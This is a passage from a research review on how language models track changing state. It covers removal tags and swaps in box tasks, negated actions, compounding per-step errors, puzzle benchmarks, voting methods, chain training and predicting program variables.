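If a model treats a removed object as gone from every box, it should fail whenever the box matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such situations. The error rates below show how often the model wrongly left the object out. The repair rates are the share of those errors that disappeared when the researchers erased the tag in the one layer where erasing it worked best.

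| Situation | Question | Errors, 13B | Errors, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

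The hat prompts are the weakest evidence because the instruction contains a mistake. A human reader might also assume the writer meant Box 3 and take the hat out. The pill prompts don't have this problem, and they resemble real procedures. For example, a repair might involve removing the screw from the left bracket while an identical screw stays in the right one. A model with only an object-level tag would tend to treat both screws as removed.

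The peach prompts also require the model to notice that the later operation cancels the earlier one. Llama-3.1-70B failed in only 1% of cases, or about three, so its 50% repair rate means little. CodeLlama-13B failed in 62% of cases, and erasing the tag repaired only a quarter of those failures. Tang and colleagues note that erasing a tag cannot teach a model to put two operations in the right order.

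The repairs confirm that the tag causes many of these errors, but they are not a general fix. The researchers knew which object the model had wrongly dropped and erased the tag for that object. Erasing every removal tag would also bring objects that really had left a box back into the answers.

### Redirecting the question after a swap

A swap leaves both objects in the scene and changes only their places, so a removal tag is little help. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied prompts in which three boxes hold three objects, two boxes swap contents, and the model has to say what one of the boxes now contains. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 3 to 12 billion parameters.

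If Box R holds a rabbit and Box S a sock before the swap, a model could either rewrite its record so that R goes with the sock, or keep the original pairs and treat a question about R as a question about S. The experiments support the second method. The researchers copied activations from a prompt with a different correct answer, either at the full stop after the swap sentence or at the colon just before the answer. Copying at the full stop affected only the box that the question named. Copying at the colon had a stronger effect, whichever box the question named, so the model seems to work out most of the swap's effect when it answers.

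A small set of attention heads accounts for most of the model's ability to pick the right object. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers kept 38 of the 672 heads and replaced the output of the others with averages. The reduced model still picked the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads, about the level of guessing. Some of these heads control which position the model attends to. When the researchers copied these heads' attention patterns from a prompt where the answer was in a different position, the model's answer shifted towards the object at that position in the current prompt.

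These results agree with Tang and colleagues' on the central point that the model leaves the original facts in place and does the updating at the end. The method works well for one swap, but each further dependent swap would need another redirection, so the model could run out of layers. Oh and Demberg repeated part of the analysis with more boxes and an irrelevant extra swap, but they did not test longer chains. Their account would fit the early failure of Gemma 4 26B in the four-object cup game.

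### Finding a fact by its place in the text

If the facts stay where they appear in the text, a model needs a way to find the right one. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied this with short lists of unchanging facts, such as who eats what. To answer a question about Bob, the model could look for the sentence containing his name, or for the second fact in the list. Zhou measured how the activations at the end of the prompt differ between a question about the first fact and one about the second, and averaged this difference over many lists. The result is a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that can be added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

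Zhou then added such vectors to the activations for new lists of four facts, with new names and foods. Adding a vector that stood for "the second fact" should make the model give the second person's food, even though the question still named the first person. This happened in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect. The effect also appeared in other Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters.

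When a sentence has two subjects, the order of names no longer matches the order of facts. If Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases, the activations for a question about the later person matched the pattern for the fact's position better than the pattern for the name's position. In longer lists, the patterns for later facts lie closer together, and the first fact is the easiest to retrieve.

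Models use order of mention here to look up facts, which is separate from whether they treat it as order in time. Because each of Zhou's facts appears once and stays true, the experiment also does not show how a model chooses between an old and a new statement about the same thing.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked at that choice in *When Context Changes*. They gave models a series of updates to one value, such as a person's preferred way of learning, and asked for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B did almost perfectly when nothing had changed, even in long prompts, but did worse as the number of old values grew. In 331 of its 333 errors on a simple version of the task, it answered with an old value of the right variable.

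When the models answered with an old preference, their activations still encoded the current one. A probe at the answer position assigned the current preference an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, the old values' share of attention was 19 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers, after allowing for prompt length. Shifting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors when the question asked for the value directly. This fault differs from the one involving the removal tag but has a similar origin, because the text still contains the superseded statement and the model has to reject it each time it answers.

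### Actions that did not happen

Procedures also mention actions that nobody performs, as in "do not drain the pasta yet". *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces the MCST benchmark, which is built around such cases. It has about 100,000 questions on short scenarios in 12 everyday settings, such as offices and restaurants. In one example, Emma picks up a pen and then does not place it on the shelf, so the model should not update its state after the second sentence.

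They tested 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier and none of them reasoning models. On matched scenarios with and without negated actions, accuracy fell by 23 to 24 percentage points in all five models they compared:

| Model | Without negated actions | With negated actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.4% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.8% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.4% | 41.2% |
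| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.2% | 39.8% |

In another test, the researchers raised the share of negated actions in steps to 40% while keeping the other sources of difficulty constant. Accuracy fell at every step, even though each negated action leaves one fewer change to track. A model that skipped those sentences would have had an easier task.

The researchers also read through 500 model errors. In 47% of them, the model treated the negated action as if it had happened. In another 18%, it applied the negation to the wrong thing, for example to the object instead of its location. Sar and colleagues compare the 47% with human errors, only 11% of which involved overlooking a negation. That comparison is biased against the models, because all five categories used for their errors concern negation, while the human figure covers mistakes of every kind.

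Accuracy fell when problems combined several demands. GPT-4o's fell from 78% on the easiest level, with two people and three to five actions, to 35% on the hardest, which has up to eight people, 25 actions, frequent negation and positions on a 10-by-10 grid. The accuracy of fifteen students who had practised the task fell from 97% to 87%. Length and space also each lowered GPT-4o's accuracy when tested separately. It scored 74% with three to five actions and 35% with 18 to 25, and adding a 5-by-5 grid lowered its accuracy from 67% to 58%.

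Explicitly telling the models to update the state only for actions that took place helped a little, raising accuracy on negated scenarios from 42% to 50% across models. Written reasoning did not reliably solve the problem either. In 21% of the faulty chains of thought, the model wrote out a changed state for an action it had just identified as negated. Giving GPT-4o a Python interpreter raised its accuracy by 8 to 9 points on questions about counts and positions, but by only about 1 point on the rest.

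The exact scores may not be fully reliable. One published sample question gives (5, 7) as the correct answer even though the character starts at (5, 5) and the question describes no completed move. High human accuracy suggests that most of the answer key is correct, and the negation effect is large and consistent enough that a few bad questions are unlikely to explain it.

This effect would be expected if models collect mentions of an object and its places instead of carrying out the steps. Such a model could associate the pen with the shelf after reading "Emma does not place the pen on the shelf" because both appear in the sentence, just as removing one pill affects another with the same name. But this connection between the two findings is a conjecture, since Sar and colleagues did not look inside the models and Tang and colleagues did not test negated actions.

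### Do the findings apply to current models?

Tang and colleagues studied CodeLlama-13B in most detail and checked parts of their analysis on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. Gemma-2-2B used a similar circuit for "put" sentences. CodeLlama-13B does poorly on the full task. Without examples in the prompt, it gave the exact contents of a box in only 5% of cases after one relevant operation, partly because it rarely recognised that a box was empty. Tang and colleagues therefore studied mainly prompts where the first word of the model's answer was right. Their findings are more convincing as an explanation of how this model finds one object than of how a stronger model produces a complete and correct list.

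The prompt also affects accuracy. After one relevant operation, Llama-3.1-70B scored 29% when it just continued the text and 91% when the prompt included two worked examples. Examples also seem to change the mechanism. In CodeLlama-13B, removing an object from one box affected neighbouring boxes more than distant ones, but this pattern disappeared when the prompt contained examples. Chat use differs even more from the main experiments, because users give instructions, hold conversations and often let the model reason first.

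Of these findings, the general strategy of leaving facts in place and combining them at the end is the most likely to carry over to answers without written steps. It appears in different families of models and in two studies with different kinds of changes, and it suits the limited depth of a transformer. Models can still use other strategies on other tasks, as gpt-oss-20b did when it kept a running total in the counting experiments.

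The removal tag is less likely to matter much in today's best models. Llama-3.1-70B made fewer of the predicted errors than CodeLlama-13B in all three situations, and almost none when an object returned. A reasoning model can also write down which pill is in which box before it answers, but it might make the same error while writing a step, so the tag could still matter there.

The evidence for stronger models comes from their behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that some newer models no longer made the simplest form of the old-value error. With 256 old values in the prompt, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right.

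Models still failed on more complicated histories. The researchers wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations that pass items between 16 slots, so that each result depends on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current contents of a slot in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 and ran out of output space before answering in another nine. Both got all 40 right when given the final state directly, so they had trouble reconstructing it from the log. These logs are closer to a long series of cup swaps than to the box task, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

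A smaller test more closely resembles the negated actions in MCST. In some logs, an operation took effect only if a later line confirmed it. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 questions about these logs correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the log stated each effect where it happened. The sample is too small to measure the gap precisely, but the result suggests that a strong reasoning model can still make errors when it must separate what a text mentions from what happened.

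Outsiders can't examine the activations of closed models such as these, so they can't check directly for a removal tag. But the three removal tests require only text, so anyone can run them on a current model, with and without written reasoning.

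## Accuracy over long sequences of written steps

A model's number of layers limits how much it can track without writing anything down. Writing out each state removes this limit, but the model can make a mistake at each written step. How far it can follow a procedure therefore depends on its *per-step accuracy*, the probability that it carries out one step correctly, and on how its mistakes accumulate.

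### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting t steps in a row right is then p^t. The *horizon* at success rate s is the number of successive dependent steps after which that chance has fallen to s. Solving p^t = s for t gives:

```
horizon = ln s / ln p
```

| Per-step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
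|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors gets ten times as far. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this is hard to see in short tests. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score but extends the horizon from 69 steps to 693.

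The formula assumes that per-step accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that a single mistake makes the result wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration, and their experiments show that per-step accuracy does not stay constant.

### Wrong answers in the history

The task requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps many five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 40, "chair" is −15 and "river" is 7, the correct answers over three turns are 40, 25 and 32.

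Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, requiring them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would give the same result, so the model must have been less accurate on later turns than on the first.

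This could happen because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it properly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect with an error-free history, but wrong answers lowered their accuracy too. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to predict the likeliest next text tends to continue a history full of errors with more errors.

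Turning on reasoning mode removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, or because the models' reasoning on each turn did not refer back to their earlier answers. Simpler remedies worked less well. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the latest answer contains everything the next step needs. Asking models to check the previous total first helped the Gemma models until the longer answers used up their context.

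Length can also do harm without any earlier mistakes. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LongProc*, gave 23 models from 2024 and early 2025 six kinds of task with detailed instructions. In one, each city on a list has a single outgoing connection, and the model has to write out the route from one city to another. Average scores fell steeply as the required answers grew:

| Model | About 500 tokens | About 2,000 tokens | About 8,000 tokens |
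|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 83.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2 | 79.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 83.7 | 70.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.4 | 57.5 | 22.0 |

The mix of tasks differs slightly between lengths, so the columns are not exactly comparable. In a more informative experiment, Ye and colleagues split the longest answers to two of the tasks into quarters and gave the models the correct text up to the start of each quarter. The models still did worse in later quarters, so their own earlier errors can't be the whole explanation.

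Reasoning models stay accurate over much longer sequences. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, no model, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the formula held, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900.

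Numbers can be added in any order, so this task does not strictly have to be done in sequence. The researchers therefore repeated it with products of small matrices, where the order of multiplication matters. Again, models failed almost immediately without written steps and did far better with them. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, handled even the longest addition lists in Dai and Fan's study, so its limit is unknown.

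### Different parts of a step fail differently

A single step often demands several things at once, and one accuracy figure mixes them together. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored them separately. The model works through 400 records, each with a code, two numbers and a random string to copy. It has to give the number of records so far, the code in capitals and the sum of the two numbers. If the code has appeared before, the model must report a duplicate instead of processing it. The main results are for Qwen3-8B without thinking, over 20 runs:

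| Part of the task | What it requires | Errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | adding one to the previous count | none in 8,000 steps |
| Local processing | rewriting the code and adding two numbers | 0.4 to 0.5% throughout |
| Duplicate recognition | noticing a code from 5 to 300 steps earlier | 0.2% before step 200, 1.1% after |

A second set of 20 runs on another machine gave similar results. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, mostly because the task became harder. When a code had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed about as many duplicates late in the run as early on. But repeats from 150 or 300 steps earlier can occur only late in a run, and the model missed 20 of 80 repeats at a distance of 150. It also mistook new codes for duplicates 39 times after step 200, compared with once before. In a longer run, the model has to compare each new record with more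 earlier ones, so accuracy can fall without any self-conditioning.

The perfect counter was fragile. When Serval raised one of the model's earlier counts by ten, the model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Placing a block of irrelevant text before every record also broke the counter in all 20 runs, although it had little visible effect on local processing. A list of the codes seen so far cut duplicate errors to about a quarter but broke the counter in every run.

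In 200-step runs with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none when the correct count was restated before each record. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but four of those later lost it again. The reminders came from a program that had the correct count, so a real system would need its own trustworthy record. The results also come from one family of small models without reasoning, and larger versions were much better at recognising duplicates. After step 173, Qwen3-32B made about 28 times fewer duplicate-recognition errors per step than the 8B model.

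A model can also get a step wrong by looking up the wrong rule. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tests rule lookup with a *finite-state machine*, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them according to fixed rules. A typical rule is "From cat, on action red, go to desk." The prompt lists all the rules, and on each turn the model receives one action and gives the new state.

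Samiei and colleagues compared two machines with 80 rules each, one with 40 states and 2 possible actions, the other with 2 states and 40 actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was still perfect after 50 turns on the machine with 40 states, but reached only about 50% on the one with 2 states. They suggest that it had trouble picking the right rule from 40 similar ones. The 50% may be no better than chance, since a random guess between two states is right half the time, but the paper is unclear about whether a correct state still counts after an earlier mistake.

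On a smaller machine with 4 states and 5 actions, accuracy collapsed when a turn contained two actions instead of one. Turning on reasoning restored much of the lost accuracy, because the model could write down the state between the two actions. Later models do better on long runs, as GPT-5.6 Terra did on Dai and Fan's small state machine.

### Ninety-five steps of arithmetic

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, checked the intermediate values as well as the final answers. Their procedures look like this one, which starts with x = 8 and y = 7:

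| Instruction | Correct value |
|---|---|
| Let S1 = x | 8 |
| Let S2 = y | 7 |
| Step 1: S3 = S1 + S2 | 15 |
| Step 2: S4 = S3 − S2 | 8 |
| Step 3: S5 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| Step 4: S6 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| Step 5: S7 = S2 + S5 | 8 |

The model has to return S7. Step 5 needs S5, which the model computed two steps earlier, so step 5 has a *look-back depth* of two. The researchers varied this depth from one to seven, the procedure's length from 5 to 95 steps, the operations, and the size of the numbers. They ran 55,000 procedures on 15 open models, mostly reasoning models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

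Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. The compounding formula predicts a much larger drop. A 63% success rate on 5 steps implies a per-step accuracy of about 91%, and a model with that accuracy would almost never complete 95 steps. Much of the difference comes from averaging over different models and tasks. For example, if one model never makes a mistake and another gets each step right 80% of the time, their average accuracy is 66% after 5 steps and still 50% after 95. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one model's per-step accuracy.

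Scores varied widely between models. Across all lengths, gpt-oss-120b got 60% right, DeepSeek-V3.2 57%, Kimi K2.5 56% and Mistral 7B 1.5%. Some low scores may have little to do with arithmetic, because the prompt asked for every intermediate step but also for an output containing only the final answer. Olmo 3 7B Think scored 2%, and in one published sample it answered 42, the number the prompt used to illustrate the answer format.

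For the ten models that usually showed their work, the researchers found the first incorrect step in each answer. Before that step, the models had completed an average of 89% of the steps in 5-step procedures and 28%, or about 27 steps, in 95-step procedures. A constant per-step accuracy of 96% would give 89% and 25%, so the compounding formula fits these figures fairly well. The fit may be partly luck, because differences between models raise the average on long procedures and could hide a decline in each model's per-step accuracy.

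Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, though some were just rounding. Accepting answers within 1% of the correct value instead of 0.1% raised Magistral Small's share of steps completed before an error from 52% to 85%. State-tracking errors (skipped steps and wrong or swapped values) rose from 23% of first errors on 5-step procedures to 36% on 95-step ones.

Panda and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by an average of about 24 percentage points as look-back depth increased from one to seven. Among outputs from the same ten models that showed intermediate steps, accuracy fell less, from 32% to 22%, with most of the drop occurring by a depth of four. Using the wrong earlier value accounted for 15% of first errors at a depth of one and 22 to 26% at greater depths.

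Models also left steps out or never gave an answer. The share of outputs with a readable answer was 25 percentage points lower on the longest procedures than on the shortest. Missing answers made up 29% of all failures on 5-step procedures and 43% on 95-step ones. The share of outputs showing the right number of steps also fell between the shortest and longest procedures, by 57 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and by 54 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

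For seven of the ten models, 12 to 20% of examples had a correct answer but at least one wrong step. In the procedure above, for example, a model could get S6 wrong and still return 8, because S6 has no effect on the result.

The size of the numbers accounts for some of the decline. Repeated multiplication could produce results as large as 10^190, and models scored about 35 points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction. But accuracy also fell when every value stayed below 100, from 60% on procedures with 5 or 15 steps to 34% on those with 85 or 95. The largest models did much better on the easier settings. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 97% of 2,000 procedures right, averaged over all lengths, when the inputs were decimals between 0 and 1, the look-back depth was one, and the operations were either all additions or a mixture. The study did not include commercial models such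 as GPT or Claude.

### The dispute over puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can grow while their rules stay the same. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size, even when the prompt explained how to solve them. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning.

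Compounding errors alone would produce this kind of collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 8 disks (255 moves) 77% of the time, 10 disks (1,023 moves) 36% of the time and 12 disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy on the whole puzzle drops sharply even though accuracy per move stays the same.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that lists the AI model Claude Opus as an author, raised two problems with the experiments. First, the full list of moves for larger towers was longer than the models could output. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. Second, some versions of another puzzle had no solution. In it, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and a boat with three places is too small for six or more pairs. The researchers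 had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also found that the same models could write a short program that solved large towers, as Pushkin and Abbé (2026) note in *LEAD*.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Varela and colleagues reran the experiments. When they used only solvable river puzzles, the models solved very large ones. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, where the list of moves is short enough to fit within the output limit. The objection about unsolvable puzzles therefore holds up well, but output limits explain only part of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi.

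Sinha and colleagues argue that the models had the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves before making a mistake. The models' ability to write a program that solves the problem supports this, but it does not show that they can carry out the plan step by step, which matters when a procedure can't easily be turned into code.

### Giving the model one step at a time

One way to keep a long history from interfering is to use a new model call for each step. A program gives the model the instructions and the current state, the model returns one move and the new state, and the program passes that state to the next call. In 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used this method to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than a million moves. They asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it led the others by a set number of votes.

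Pushkin and Abbé tested this approach on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces start on the left of a row and n blue pieces on the right, with one empty space between them. The player has to swap the two groups by sliding pieces forward or jumping them over one piece of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt explained the best strategy for both puzzles.

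On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. Voting works well in this situation. If every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer and the winner needs a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong result is:

```
e^3 / (e^3 + (1 - e)^3)
```

Here e is the error rate of a single vote. With e = 8%, the voting result is wrong only 0.07% of the time.

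In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, the models failed a few steps more than half the time, though they got nearly all the others right. This happened with o4-mini from 12 pieces per side and with GPT-5.2 at 15. Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. When e = 60%, it selects the wrong answer 77% of the time.

These hard steps also make the compounding formula inaccurate when p is an average over all steps. With thirteen pieces per side, the game requires 195 moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes it in 14% of attempts. A model that makes the same average number of errors, but nearly all of them on two moves, almost never succeeds. For a given average accuracy, an uneven spread of errors always lowers the chance of a perfect run.

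Most errors on the hard steps were mistakes in copying the board. o4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long row of red pieces, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a long row of blue pieces. Models have similar trouble counting identical items. This problem does not arise in the Tower of Hanoi because each disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces or the positions on the board, but they did not test this.

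The paper's own method, LEAD, restores a little of the model's context. If repeated answers for the next move all agree, the program accepts the move. If they disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before, and a vote decides the move. This can help because a step that is hard on its own may be easy as part of a sequence. On the hardest move in the 15-piece game, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that position, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. A history of correct moves can therefore help a model, even though a history of errors can harm it.

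The results for o4-mini, over 50 attempts at each size, were:

| Pieces per side | Moves | One call per step | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

LEAD used about 7 million tokens per game with 13 pieces, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 460,000 for one call per step. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting solved games with 17 pieces in 80% of attempts. The method needs a compact description of the current state and a clear definition of a step, which puzzles provide but many everyday procedures lack.

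### Training on chains of problems

Another approach is to train models on long tasks. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school maths problems so that each answer became a number in the next problem. In one chain, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times this amount. She has half the money and receives $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, so she needs $5 more. The 5 then becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year.

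Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of chains with two problems, but it solved only 35.1%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, produced very different results depending on the length of the chains:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
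| No extra training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Prediction from independent errors | 82.8% | 68.5% | 56.7% | 38.9% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| One problem at first, then longer chains up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Motwani and colleagues explain the gap by adding a factor σ to the formula, so that the chance of solving each further problem is p × σ. The factor stands for abilities that only chains require, such as carrying a result forward, and they suggest that it shrinks as chains grow. Their scores for the model before they trained it imply values of 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for the second to fifth problems, which are all well below 1 but do not decline steadily. Some of the gap may also come from the problems themselves, which are from GSM8K, a public collection. The model's earlier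 training may have included similar ones, and linking the problems changes the numbers in them.

Training on single problems hardly improved performance on chains. Training only on chains of five did not work either, because the model solved so few of them that it rarely received a reward. Starting with single problems and then lengthening the chains worked best, since the model could already solve some examples at each stage. The trained model still scored far below 47% on chains of five, the accuracy expected from its improved single-problem accuracy if errors were independent.

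Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on propositional logic and from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. It rose only slightly, from 16.0% to 18.7%, on a test of following links between random strings, and it fell slightly on geometry.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar pattern with operations on data structures. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A chained task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single steps and another on chains, with the same number of training steps. The copy trained on single steps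 improved on them but did poorly on chains, while the copy trained on chains improved on chains and did about as well as the first copy on single steps.

The difference between training on single steps and training on chains was clearest in tasks that combine the results of separate sequences of steps, as when melted butter and whisked eggs are combined in a pan. The model trained on single steps was almost perfect on each part, but its accuracy on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer. Training on chains helped considerably, though accuracy still dropped steeply on longer problems. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also did better with chain training when insertions and deletions alternated.

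He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They show that a model's failure rate on a chain is at most its single-step error rate multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the single-step examples cover the situations that arise in chains. Even with ideal coverage, this factor is at least the number of steps, which matches the compounding formula when errors are rare. With poor coverage, it can be much larger. For example, a model might learn to insert items into tidy lists but rarely see the kind of list that earlier changes leave behind.

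## Tracking variables in programs and pieces on a chessboard

Unlike box problems and chains of random arithmetic, which exist only to test models, programs and chess games have other uses, and researchers can check them just as exactly. At every step, each variable has one definite value and each square is either empty or holds a particular piece. Every change follows fixed rules, so a computer can replay the history and supply the correct state after each step. This isn't possible for a recipe, because nobody can say exactly when some changes happen, such as eggs setting.

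Models with access to tools could run the program or replay the game, so researchers turn those tools off to find out what models can work out on their own.

### Outputs and intermediate values of real programs

In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, models answer four questions about each of 400 cases. Most of the programs are solutions to programming contests, and the rest are textbook algorithms and one library routine. The models have to give:

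- what the program prints for an input that makes it run briefly
- what it prints for an input that makes it run longer
- the values of several variables partway through a loop in the longer run
- the values of the same variables just after that loop ends

One of the programs reads a string of 0s and 1s. It keeps two counts, cnt0 and cnt1, and a running total, ans, which all start at zero. When it reads a 0, cnt0 becomes 1 and cnt1 becomes the sum of the two old counts. When it reads a 1, cnt0 takes the old value of cnt1, and cnt1 becomes the old cnt0 plus 1. The program then adds the new cnt1 to ans. For the short input, 00110, it prints 9:

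| Digit read | cnt0 | cnt1 | ans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Each count in this program affects the other, which is the kind of change transformers did worst on in StateBench. The longer input is 01 repeated 501 times, for which the program prints 251,502. The question about the middle of the loop asks for the values of ans and cnt1 after 501 of the 1,002 digits, which are 63,250 and 500.

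These are the results for all 400 cases, with missing answers counted as wrong:

| Model | Reasoning | Short run, output | Longer run, output | Longer run, mid-loop values | Longer run, values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
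| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The short and longer runs use the same program, so they can be compared in pairs. In 528 of the 2,397 Python pairs, the model was right on the short input and wrong on the longer one, and in 147 the reverse was true. Among the models with high reasoning, the counts were 339 and 26.

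A longer input also changes other things, such as which branches the program takes, how large the numbers get and how much it prints. After adjusting for question type, model and program source, the researchers estimated that doubling a run's length raised the odds of an error by about 5%, an increase too small to distinguish from no effect. More complicated branching did not consistently produce more errors either. The longer runs were clearly harder, but the number of steps may not be the main reason.

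### Why outputs are easier than the states behind them

Every model got the program's output right more often than the values after the loop. In the example, the final value of ans is also what the program prints, so a model that followed the run to the end would have both answers. With high reasoning, the models did slightly worse on the values after the loop than on those halfway through it, so how late in the run a value occurs does little to explain why outputs are easier.

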